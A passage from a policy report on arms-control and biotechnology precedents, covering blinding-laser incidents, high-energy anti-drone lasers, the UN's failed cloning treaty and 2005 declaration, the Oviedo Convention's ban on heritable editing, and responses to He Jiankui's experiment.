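| November 2025 | British patrol aircraft north of Scotland | Russian ship *Yantar* | No injuries reported |

None of these cases has been shown to breach the protocol. The 1997 incident happened before the ban took effect, and American investigators who searched part of the ship found no laser. The reported effects in the later cases were temporary or minor, which suggests dazzlers or rangefinders, and the countries involved were not at war with each other. China denied the accusations over Djibouti. After the 2020 incident, the US Navy complained that the Chinese ship had broken a code of conduct for encounters at sea, which does cover lasers in peacetime.

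The Korean incident could be more serious. American officials suspected that North Korea had used a Chinese ZM-87. If so, China or someone else had exported at least one. A Chinese sale after May 1999, when the protocol took effect for China, would have broken its ban on transfers. No public evidence shows whether or when a sale took place.

In December 2015 the Chinese military's newspaper reported that the army had several types of laser gun. It called them blinding weapons and said they were mainly for use against night-vision equipment. The protocol allows states to own them, but their existence casts some doubt on Human Rights Watch's statement a month earlier that blinding lasers "have never been produced". Norinco also had one for sale in 1995. The claim that nobody has used such a weapon in war is better supported, since no government has confirmed a case.

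### High-energy lasers against drones

The military lasers now spreading fastest are much more powerful than anything the delegates discussed. They burn through drones and small rockets, and each shot costs a few dollars at most, while an interceptor missile costs thousands or more. The US Navy has fitted a laser of about 60 kilowatts to a destroyer. Israel used lasers to shoot down Hezbollah drones during the war that began in 2023. Its army received the first Iron Beam, a 100-kilowatt system, in December 2025. Britain plans to install its DragonFire laser on a warship in 2027.

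Article 1 does not prohibit lasers designed to destroy equipment, but these weapons can still injure eyes. A beam that misses a drone continues for many kilometres, and light reflected from the target can injure people far from the line of fire. Article 2 requires the parties to take precautions, such as checking for aircraft behind the target and setting the beam to cut off when one enters its path. As more armies adopt these lasers, accidental blinding will probably become a bigger risk than the deliberate blinding the protocol was written to prevent.

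A soldier could also point one of these lasers at a person. The protocol would not clearly prohibit that, though the older rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering might.

### Was the ban preemptive, and was it cheap?

The ICRC's *Ban on Blinding Laser Weapons to Become Binding International Law* (1998) describes the protocol as the second ban on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle, after the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. But the lasers were nearly ready for mass production, so some critics discount the case as a precedent for banning emerging technologies.

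The ban was less preemptive because the weapons were close to production, but this also makes it more impressive. The Pentagon cancelled a contract and Norinco apparently withdrew a product, whereas giving up imaginary weapons would have required no sacrifice. The approach of production also helped the campaign. Doswald-Beck recalls that news of the American and Chinese weapons in 1995 was discouraging at first, but it ended the indifference of ministries that had thought such lasers were far in the future. For nine years, the ICRC and Sweden had struggled to interest governments in a weapon that few of them believed in. Campaigns for a ban at an earlier stage would probably face the same difficulty.

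The more serious objection is that states gave up little by accepting the ban. Critics, including Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholar who rejected the laser ban as a precedent in 2015, argue that blinding lasers were a narrow category of weapon, had little military value and were easy to replace. Goldblat also thought their military usefulness was limited, though he still considered the protocol an important achievement. Much of the negotiating record supports the critics. The United States, Britain and France accepted the protocol only after ensuring that it would still allow rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack optics. An army can also still stop an enemy soldier from aiming by dazzling or shooting him.

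There are two good replies. First, armed forces did want such lasers. By 1992 the US Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had all drawn up formal requirements for small, light laser weapons. Lodal could still say that there was no requirement for permanent blinding, because the services had asked for weapons to jam optics or dazzle people. But the Pentagon then cancelled LCMS, which the protocol's text arguably allowed, so the United States gave up somewhat more than it had to.

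Second, a weapon can be worth banning because rivals could copy it. The ICRC told delegates that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts at one of its meetings predicted that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this prospect helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons. It cites no officer who said so, but the Pentagon gave a similar reason when it cancelled LCMS. On this view, the ban benefited the United States, whose soldiers relied heavily on their eyes to aim and observe.

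Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon and would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare", but argues that autonomous weapons would be far more dangerous, so the need to ban them is greater. That danger is a reason to want a ban, but it doesn't show that states would accept one, and a more useful weapon is harder to give up.

Events since 1995 don't settle the argument. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma helped prevent the weapons' use in war, even by states that never joined the protocol. The predicted spread of cheap blinding lasers to terrorists and governments outside the protocol has not happened, although the technology is old and the parts are easy to buy. If the weapon had been very useful, some of them would probably have used it by now. But it might also have been much easier to get if American and Chinese factories had kept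 making it.

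## Human cloning: a failed UN treaty and the declaration that replaced it

Governments at the Vienna laser talks disagreed about whether to give up the weapon. When the United Nations took up human cloning in 2001, every government that spoke opposed cloning a baby, but they never wrote a treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, and governments immediately interpreted its main clause in opposite ways.

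### Nuclear transfer and its two uses

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an udder cell of an adult ewe. They took an egg from a second ewe and removed the nucleus, which holds almost all of a cell's DNA. Then they placed the udder cell against the emptied egg and applied electric pulses, which fused the two and started the egg dividing. About a week later they moved the embryo to the womb of another ewe. They fused 277 eggs, obtained 29 embryos fit to transfer, and produced one lamb.

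This technique, nuclear transfer, is the first step in both kinds of human cloning. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the cloned embryo in a woman's womb, and the child would be almost a genetic twin of the person who supplied the cell. In research cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then extract its stem cells, which can grow into any kind of tissue. Extracting them destroys the embryo. Supporters called this therapeutic cloning because they hoped to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept, although nobody had yet treated a patient with such tissue.

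Governments condemned reproductive cloning within months of Dolly's announcement. The World Health Organization's member states called it ethically unacceptable in May 1997. That November, UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, adopted a declaration on the human genome whose Article 11 named reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to human dignity that states should not permit. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against reproductive cloning for signature in January 1998, but only a minority of the world's states could be expected to join.

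### The French and German proposal

On 7 August 2001 several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone people. Radio Free Europe reported that France's health minister had called on Italy to stop one of them, the fertility doctor Severino Antinori, from practising medicine (McMahon 2001). The same week, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty.

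France and Germany proposed banning only reproductive cloning because they expected a wider treaty to fail. They were not trying to protect research cloning, which both had already banned at home, according to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, an account by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian campaign group. The United Nations summary of the Assembly's Legal Committee meeting quotes Germany's delegate, Christian Much, as saying that only a narrow text gave states a chance to "win the race against some irresponsible researchers". He also wanted a binding rule, so that laboratories in strict countries would not lose out to those elsewhere.

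In December 2001 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a negotiating committee. France and Germany hoped for a treaty before the end of 2003.

Before the committee first met in February 2002, an American company announced that it had cloned a human embryo for research. The embryo had stopped growing after a few cell divisions, but the announcement drew attention to research cloning, which the proposal left out. Arthur Caplan, an American bioethicist, told the delegates that clones would be ordinary people made in an unusual way, like test-tube babies. The real ethical question, he said, was whether a human embryo deserved the same respect as an adult. That question came to dominate the negotiation, although the committee had no mandate to answer it.

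### The case for banning everything

By the autumn of 2002, Spain, the United States, Costa Rica and others had proposed a rival treaty to ban all human cloning. Their two main arguments concerned enforcement and embryos.

The American delegate, Sichan Siv, argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be hard to enforce. Once laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, he said, it would be almost impossible to control what people did with them, including bringing one to birth. His argument has some force, because research cloning spreads the skills that reproductive cloning requires. But an embryo becomes a baby only if a doctor implants it, and states can ban and punish implantation. Britain began licensing research cloning in 2004, and nobody is known to have implanted an embryo from a licensed laboratory, though few laboratories did this research.

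The argument about embryos was harder to settle by compromise. Costa Rica held that human life begins at conception. A narrow treaty would let scientists make cloned embryos but forbid anyone to implant them, so all of those embryos would have to die. Governments that shared Costa Rica's view saw such a treaty as worse than incomplete, because signing it would mean endorsing a rule that required the destruction of human lives. The title of *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*, by the Catholic-led campaign group C-Fam, refers to this objection.

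According to the United Nations summary of the October 2002 debate, Liechtenstein's delegate, Jonathan Huston, answered that the French and German text would discourage unethical behaviour in every state without encouraging it in any. A state that wanted to ban research cloning could still do so, as Norway was doing while it backed the narrow treaty. Huston also warned that many countries could never sign a total ban. He was probably right about the narrow treaty's practical effects, since no government was waiting for one before it allowed research cloning. But this did not address the objection of a government that opposed endorsing the text at all.

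Delegates proposed several compromises, such as a permanent ban on reproductive cloning with a temporary one on research cloning, or a treaty with optional rules on research. Each was too permissive for one side or too strict for the other. By then about 40 countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society considers that enough to block the broad agreement a treaty needed.

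The committee put off the decision for a year. "We very strongly feel that no decision is better than a bad decision," an American official told Reuters, according to the science news site SciDev.Net (Mantell, 2002). Some observers speculated that Washington wanted deadlock because it would please religious conservatives without restricting American companies. The official's remark does show that the United States was willing to go without a ban rather than accept one that covered only reproductive cloning.

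### Postponement by one vote

Positions hardened in 2003, when Germany's parliament told its government to stop supporting a treaty that seemed to tolerate research cloning, and Belgium took over as the leading sponsor of the narrower text. Belgium's draft required states to ban reproductive cloning and to control research cloning through their choice of a ban, a moratorium or legislation. It had 14 sponsors, including Britain, China and Japan. Costa Rica's draft, which called for a ban on both kinds of cloning, had 45 sponsors, including the United States, Italy and Spain.

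The United States wanted a treaty that would have been stricter than its own law, as The Washington Times (2003) noted. The House of Representatives had passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and again in February 2003, but the Senate had passed neither bill. The Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty with the same content, which would have required a two-thirds vote.

On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone discussion of cloning for two years so that states could look for a consensus. The Legal Committee, on which every UN member sits, agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The roll-call in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists France, Germany, Belgium, Britain and China among the 80. Uganda voted against the motion, although it belonged to the Organization,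 because it wanted a total ban without delay.

The motion kept both drafts from a vote. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, supporters of the total ban knew they had enough votes to start negotiations on their own terms. The General Assembly can decide by majority, so no single country could have blocked them, unlike in the laser talks, which required consensus. But a majority can't force a country to ratify a treaty. A month later the British delegate said that his country would never join a global ban on therapeutic cloning, and China, Japan and Singapore were just as unlikely to join. A total ban would have left out many of the countries where scientists were most likely to clone human embryos.

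In December the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, and in 2004 both drafts returned to the Assembly. Australia now supported the total ban, according to National Catholic Register's *U.N. Cloning Showdown*, and President Bush asked the Assembly to adopt one. Neither side could gather enough support to settle the matter.

Italy, a sponsor of the total ban, then proposed a non-binding declaration that called on states to prohibit "any attempts to create human life through cloning processes". A government could take "human life" to mean either a baby or an embryo. A Belgian diplomat, Marc Pecsteen, told reporters that the delegates needed "some more playing with words", according to Associated Press' *Italy offers compromise on cloning* (2004). On 19 November the Legal Committee dropped both treaty drafts and agreed to work on a declaration.

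### "Inasmuch as"

The final text came out of three days of talks in February 2005. The committee's chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, withdrew his compromise when it did not win general support, and Honduras reintroduced it as its own proposal. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), Belgium tried to replace the main paragraph but lost the vote 55 to 52, with 42 abstentions. The committee approved the text by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions.

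On 8 March the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 states abstaining and 36 absent, so 44 percent of the 191 members voted for it. Seven absent states, including Russia, later said they had meant to vote in favour, which would have brought the total to 91, still less than half.

Paragraph (b) of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity ...". Two parts of this sentence are ambiguous.

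"Inasmuch as" can mean "because". On that reading, every form of human cloning offends human dignity, and states should ban them all. It can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states should ban only the forms that offend human dignity, and each government decides which those are. The first meaning is more natural in English, especially after "all forms". But the French version, which has equal standing, uses *dans la mesure où*, which usually means "to the extent that".

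The meaning of "human life" is just as uncertain. Spain's delegate wanted "human being" instead, because a government can accept that an embryo is living human tissue without accepting that it is a person. South Africa's delegate said that therapeutic cloning was consistent with the declaration because it aimed to protect human life by curing disease. He also said the language was "deliberately ambiguous" so that states could continue their research.

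Supporters of a total ban claimed a victory. Bush said the international community had made clear that human cloning was "an affront to human dignity", according to The Washington Times (2005). UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) also described the declaration as covering cloning for medical treatment. Britain, India and the Netherlands voted against it because they feared it would be read that way, and Britain and India said their policies would not change.

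The preamble somewhat supports the narrower reading, because it cites UNESCO's Article 11, which names only reproductive cloning. Belgium's proposal to add that citation passed by 59 votes to 47. But neither reading is clearly wrong, and no court or committee has authority to choose between them.

The ambiguity also makes the vote a poor guide to what governments thought about cloning. Norway and Canada prohibited both kinds at home but voted against the declaration, Norway because it was being adopted without consensus and Canada because of its ambiguity. Hungary voted in favour mainly to send a message against the birth of cloned babies. Germany voted in favour, but its delegate had said in committee that it was "not a day to celebrate".

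### Attempts to reopen the question at UNESCO

In 2008 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts, began considering whether the world needed a stronger rule. Its working group thought the existing texts inadequate and favoured reconsidering a binding ban on reproductive cloning. Government representatives on a separate UNESCO committee were reluctant to reopen the debate so soon after treaty talks had failed at the UN in New York. The experts finished this work in 2011, and no negotiations followed. In 2015, in a wider report on the human genome and human rights, they again recommended a binding ban, which also led to no negotiations.

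By then the dispute that had defeated the treaty mattered much less to scientists. In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk had announced the most celebrated advance in research cloning, stem cells taken from a cloned human embryo, but his university found in January 2006 that he had fabricated the data. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into something very like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos, with mouse cells in 2006 and human cells in 2007. A team in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but most laboratories had already moved to Yamanaka's method.

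This ought to have made a treaty easier to agree on, since Britain and others had less research to protect. But governments also had less reason to spend time on one, because nobody had cloned a baby and many countries already had their own laws.

### National laws

Many of the important national laws are older than the declaration. Japan made reproductive cloning a crime in 2000. Britain did so in December 2001, less than three weeks after a judge ruled that its existing embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. France made it a "crime against the human species" in 2004, punishable by up to 30 years in prison. By the late 2010s, about 70 countries had a ban, according to a common estimate.

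These countries all prohibit reproductive cloning but differ over research, much as they did at the United Nations. Australia voted for the declaration in March 2005 and legalised research cloning in December 2006. Spain sponsored the total ban in 2003, but voted against the declaration after a change of government and allowed nuclear transfer for research in 2007. China voted against the declaration, and its criminal code has prohibited implanting a cloned human embryo since 2021.

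The United States called for legislation in other countries but still has no federal law against human cloning. Congress bars federal money for research that creates embryos, and about a dozen states prohibit reproductive cloning. The Food and Drug Administration says that anyone attempting reproductive cloning needs its permission, but nobody has tested that claim in court.

### Claims, monkeys and the missing human clone

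In October 2002 Much told the Legal Committee that two doctors had "credibly announced" that the first cloned baby might be born within a year or two. That December Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, but it never allowed anyone to test her DNA. The company was linked to the Raëlian movement, which believes that aliens created humanity. Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist, said in 2004 that he had implanted a cloned embryo in a woman, and later that he had tried with several others, but he reported no births. No independent scientist has ever verified a cloned human being.

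There were good technical reasons for this. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and for years attempts to clone monkeys from body cells failed. In 2003 a group in Pittsburgh proposed that these attempts failed because removing the nucleus from a monkey's egg also removes proteins the egg needs to divide properly. Some scientists concluded that cloning a person might be impossible with existing methods.

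In January 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced the first two monkeys cloned in the same way as Dolly the sheep. To produce them, the scientists used cells from a fetus and transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. With cells from an adult, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and the only two babies born alive soon died. Chinese scientists reported in 2024 that a cloned rhesus monkey had lived more than two years, though it was the only one of its group to survive.

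A doctor who tried to clone a person would need dozens of women willing to go through failed pregnancies, and would have to expect dead or disabled babies. That risk probably explains the absence of human clones better than anything the General Assembly did. The attempt would also expose the doctor to prosecution or the loss of a medical licence in most countries, even without a law on cloning.

Low demand is a weaker explanation. Most infertile couples have easier options, including donated eggs or sperm and the injection of a single sperm into an egg, a technique from the early 1990s. But Zavos found women willing to try cloning, and companies now charge tens of thousands of dollars to clone dead pets. Some people would pay for a copy of a child or a parent if it were safe.

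The declaration probably had little effect. It is not binding and has no way to verify compliance, and the states that voted against it already opposed reproductive cloning. Few, if any, governments seem to have changed their laws because of it, and Australia loosened its restrictions on research cloning within two years. Campaigners who cite the declaration as a precedent for AI red lines would have a stronger one in the national laws against reproductive cloning, which carry prison sentences and reflect a near-universal moral objection.

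Even those laws have not faced a hard test. Until 2018 scientists could not clone a monkey in this way, so nobody can tell how many would have tried to clone a person if it had been legal. The absence of human clones since then is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because the remaining obstacles are the failure rate and the law. If researchers bring the failure rate down to roughly that of ordinary fertility treatment, preventing human cloning will depend mostly on the law, and the United States and many smaller countries have no national ban.

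## Heritable genome editing: a European treaty and voluntary moratoria

A European treaty against cloning was already in force while the United Nations was failing to write one. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, had opened the Oviedo Convention for signature in April 1997. The convention also prohibits heritable genome editing, which means changing DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. It is the only binding treaty that does so. The United States, China and Britain, which have many of the leading laboratories, have not joined. In those countries, the limits come from national law and scientists' voluntary moratoria, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist broke both.

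### A ban defined by aim

Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) lets doctors and scientists modify a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if their aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". According to the convention's official explanatory report, the drafters most feared that someone would set out to produce individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics. But the ban also applies to couples who only want to spare their children an inherited disease.

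The ban depends on the aim of an intervention. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy can damage the DNA in a patient's eggs or sperm, but the explanatory report confirms that Article 13 permits them because the damage is an unwanted side effect. European Union law on clinical trials instead prohibits gene therapy trials that result in changes to the DNA a patient can pass on, whatever the doctor intended.

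This kind of ban is harder to apply to embryos. A doctor who edited an embryo could claim that the aim was to treat the future child, and that the child's descendants would inherit the change only as a side effect. This defence is weak, because the child is already a descendant of the couple and the inheritance is certain. But the explanatory report's list of what nobody may modify for procreation included only sperm and eggs, so for 25 years whether the ban covered embryos depended on interpretation.

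Article 13 allows laboratory research as long as an ethics body approves it and nobody uses the edited cells to start a pregnancy. Article 18 prohibits creating human embryos for research, so scientists in countries that have joined the treaty can only use embryos left over from fertility treatment.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows that 31 of the Council's 46 members had ratified the convention by November 2025, most recently Armenia. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine have signed without ratifying. Britain, Germany, Belgium, Austria and Ireland have never signed. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia could have signed from the start but did not, while China could join only by invitation.

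None of these governments appears to have stayed out because it wanted to allow heritable editing. Germany thought the convention too weak in protecting people who cannot consent to research. Article 17 permits some research on such people, including patients with severe dementia, even when it will not benefit them directly, provided the risk is minimal. DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, a page from a German ethics reference centre, describes a fierce controversy over this in a country that remembered Nazi medical experiments. Most German experts, however, rejected the critics' more sweeping claims. Germany, Belgium and Poland abstained when the Council's ministers adopted the text in 1996.

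Britain had the opposite complaint, although ministers gave Parliament only procedural reasons for not signing. In 2004 they were still waiting to settle domestic policy on the "complex ethical and legal issues", according to Hansard (2004), the parliamentary record. The conflict with Article 18 was probably more important, because British law had allowed scientists to create embryos for research since 1990. Britain could have kept that law by entering a reservation under Article 36. But reservations cover only conflicting laws already in force when a state joins, so a government that expected its law to loosen later had good reason to stay out.

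These absences weaken the ban on heritable editing less than one would expect from the numbers. Germany and Britain prohibit the practice in national law, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* acknowledges. The parties have also left Article 13 unchanged. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* lists reservations mostly about transplants of tissue from children and none about changes to the genome.

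### The protocol on cloning

In January 1998, 19 European states signed an additional protocol against human cloning in Paris. The signing drew unusual publicity because Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, had announced less than a week earlier that he would clone a child within two years. Britain found the protocol too strict and Germany found it too mild, according to the Associated Press' *European countries sign ban on human cloning*.

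The protocol bans any attempt to create a human being who is genetically identical to another, living or dead, but does not define "human being". The Netherlands declared on signing that it understood the term to mean only a person who has been born, which would leave research cloning legal. States with stricter views could read it as covering embryos. This ambiguity caused little trouble because each party applies the protocol through its own law, but it made the UN declaration contentious seven years later.

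A state can sign the protocol only if it has signed the convention. The British government told Parliament that it fully supported the principle of the cloning ban but could not sign the protocol because it had not signed the convention (Hansard, 1999). A government that wanted only to ban cloned babies therefore also had to accept rules on embryo research and organ transplants. The protocol entered into force in March 2001, and 24 states had ratified it by November 2025. France is not among them, despite its own severe law and President Chirac's criticism of other countries for not signing.

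The protocol contained no penalties of its own, as press reports noted at the time, but the parent convention requires its parties to impose sanctions, and that requirement also applies to the protocol.

### Enforcement and the 2022 clarifications

The convention leaves enforcement to each party. A party must write the rules into its own law, allow its courts to stop violations at short notice and provide appropriate penalties. The convention provides for no inspections and gives parties no procedure for bringing complaints against each other. The Council's Secretary General can ask a government to explain how its law implements the convention. A party can leave with three months' notice.

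The European Court of Human Rights has only an advisory role under Article 29, which lets it interpret the convention if a government or the responsible committee asks. The committee made its first request in 2019, about psychiatric patients, and the judges declined to answer. Nobody can sue a state for breaching Article 13 alone. However, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo points out that the court has cited the convention in human rights cases, including some against states that had not ratified it. One was a 2007 British case about a woman who wanted to use frozen embryos after her former partner had withdrawn his consent.

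Article 32 requires the parties to review the convention as science develops. The committee in charge began re-examining Article 13 in November 2020 and finished in June 2022. It decided that the conditions for changing the article "were not met", according to the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13 of the Convention* (2022), and issued clarifications instead:

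- The ban covers research as well as medical treatment.
- Nobody may use edited embryos, eggs, sperm or the cells they develop from for procreation. This closed the gap in the explanatory report.
- Laboratory research on embryos needs the same ethical approval as research on eggs and sperm.
- Preventive and therapeutic purposes must relate to a disease that international medical standards recognise, such as the World Health Organization's classification.

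One delegation said it would abstain, but none opposed the text. The clarifications supplement the explanatory report and are not binding. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, took the outcome as proof that the ban was not out of date. The outcome may also reflect how hard the convention is to amend. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the committee and the approval of the Council's ministers, and it binds only the parties that accept it.

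### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In 2015 the British Parliament allowed doctors to use a healthy donor's mitochondria to prevent such disease.

British doctors use a method called pronuclear transfer. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. Each fertilised egg briefly holds two small packets of DNA, one from the egg and one from the sperm. The doctors discard the packets in the donor's egg and replace them with those from the mother's egg. The child gets about 20,000 genes from the parents and 37 from the donor. Only a girl will pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

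In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born through mitochondrial donation there, to seven women. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 percent, well below the level that usually causes disease.

Britain has never joined the convention, so it did not breach Article 13, but the case shows how unclear the article's limits are. The British government accepted that mitochondrial donation changes what future generations inherit. It denied that this was genetic modification, arguing that doctors do not alter the DNA in the nucleus. Doctors also replace the mitochondria whole rather than editing their DNA.

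The wording of Article 13 favours the stricter view. It prohibits "any" modification, biologists normally count mitochondrial DNA as part of the genome, and doctors carry out the procedure to give the child different mitochondrial DNA. But the convention's supporters have hesitated to adopt it. *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Schennach, 2023), a report to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, describes the British procedure as intentional germline modification, yet proposes a total prohibition that covers only nuclear DNA. In 2019 a clinic in Athens announced the birth of a boy after a similar procedure, although Greece had been bound by the convention since it took effect in 1999. No other party appears to have objected.

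Schennach also cites two researchers who believe the campaign that won over the British Parliament is now a model for winning acceptance of embryo editing. Campaigners may well be copying it. In Britain itself, though, implanting an embryo with edited nuclear DNA is still a crime more than a decade later.

### Asilomar and the 2015 summit

Scientists who wanted to restrain heritable editing without a treaty had a famous model in the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In a letter that July, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume under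 precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this principle into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

No one seems to have broken the pause, but conditions favoured compliance. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most relied on public grants. The laboratories gave up some experiments for seven months, and the main question, how to keep altered bacteria from escaping, had a technical answer.

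In January 2015 Berg attended a small meeting in Napa, California, organized by Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the CRISPR editing method. The group urged scientists not to attempt heritable editing in patients while its implications were under discussion. Three months later a team in Guangzhou published the first experiment in editing human embryos. They used embryos that could not have developed into babies. Of the 54 they tested, only four carried the intended repair.

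That December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were settled and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Schennach calls this a moratorium, but the organisers deliberately avoided the word. They also did not say who would decide when the conditions were met. Societal consensus is particularly hard to recognise, since no vote or survey would establish it.

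In 2017 the American academies softened their position. They concluded in a report that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight, and they did not make consensus a precondition.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, used that report to support his project. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. In November 2018, just before the second summit in Hong Kong, journalists revealed that twin girls had been born. A third child was born in 2019.

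The experiment was medically unsound. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by washing his sperm, so the girls did not need the edits to be born uninfected. The edits did not reproduce the natural CCR5 mutation that He Jiankui was trying to imitate. One twin appeared to have kept a working copy of the gene, and the edits may have differed between cells within each embryo.

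Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited implanting genetically modified embryos but carried no criminal penalties. Prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. The colleagues received shorter sentences. China then changed its criminal code, and since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo has been a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

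Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and some told him not to go ahead, but none alerted the Chinese authorities in time to stop him. They had no obvious place to report the plans, and the moratorium, if it could be called that, did not require them to.

The summit's organisers condemned the experiment, but in the same statement declared that it was time to define a "translational pathway", or route from the laboratory to clinical trials. Schennach finds this push by scientists shocking. The organisers could reply that, without agreed standards, the next person to try would set his own, as He Jiankui had done. But since He had just ignored the 2015 conditions, one might reasonably have expected the organisers to tighten them.

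### Calls for a moratorium since 2018

In March 2019 Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, and 17 other scientists and ethicists proposed a moratorium in the journal *Nature*. The group included Berg; Emmanuelle Charpentier, who developed CRISPR editing with Doudna; and David Liu, whose laboratory invented a more precise method called base editing. They wanted governments, not scientists, to pledge that their countries would allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries for about two years, and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Laboratory research would continue.

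The proposal met several objections:

- **It was unnecessary.** Many countries already prohibited the practice, and Doudna said she preferred strict regulation that would last until the scientific and ethical problems were solved.
- **It might be hard to lift.** David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit and helped to organise Asilomar, worried that a formal moratorium would become rigid while the science moved on.
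- **It was vague.** George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long it would last, how anyone would enforce it and who would decide when it should end.
- **It would not stop rogues.** He had ignored the existing rules and would presumably have ignored another.

The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the plan was aimed at governments. A government that had made a public pledge would have had to check whether its own law could stop someone like He, and under Chinese law he could not have been punished for the act itself. Daley raised better questions, which Lander's group had partly answered with a fixed term and a notice period, but the group left enforcement to each country. No group of governments adopted the plan.

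In December 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee, which published its recommendations in July 2021. The committee recommended a registry of clinical trials, a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe work, and international cooperation on oversight. It also said that heritable editing should take place only in countries with domestic rules and oversight. It did not propose a treaty or a moratorium. The reporting mechanism was a sensible response to the silence of the people He Jiankui had confided in. But WHO cannot make any country follow the advice.

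Professional bodies meanwhile relaxed their wording. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its list of prohibited activities to a new category, "currently not permitted". An international commission organised by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society had already set out conditions for a first use in 2020, such as that the disease be severe and caused by a single gene, and that there be no good alternative. The third summit, in 2023, said the conditions for use had not been met.

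The strongest recent call came in May 2025, when the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, asked for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members edit the cells of existing patients, whose children do not inherit the changes. A scandal over edited babies could damage that business, so the groups have an interest in distinguishing their work from heritable editing. Their safety argument is still good. A clinic can test only a few cells from an embryo, and if the editing worked in only some cells, those tested may not represent the rest.

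### National laws and the American budget clause

The best survey of national rules is by Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who also signed the 2019 call, and three colleagues. In 2020 they examined 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96:

| Finding | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Prohibit using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy | 75 |
| Of those, allow some exception | 5 |
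| Explicitly permit it | 0 |
| Prohibit editing embryos in laboratory research | 23 |
| Explicitly permit laboratory research | 11 |

Two of Baylis's co-authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, but the figures come from published documents that anyone can check. The survey counted prohibitions in guidelines and treaties as well as laws, and 29 states were parties to the Oviedo Convention at the time. The remaining 21 of the 96 countries had no clear prohibition on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

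Baylis and her colleagues do not appear to have repeated their full count. One possible change came in 2024, when South Africa issued research guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing. Critics, including Baylis, read the guidelines as permitting it, but South African lawyers disagree about whether an older health law prohibits it anyway.

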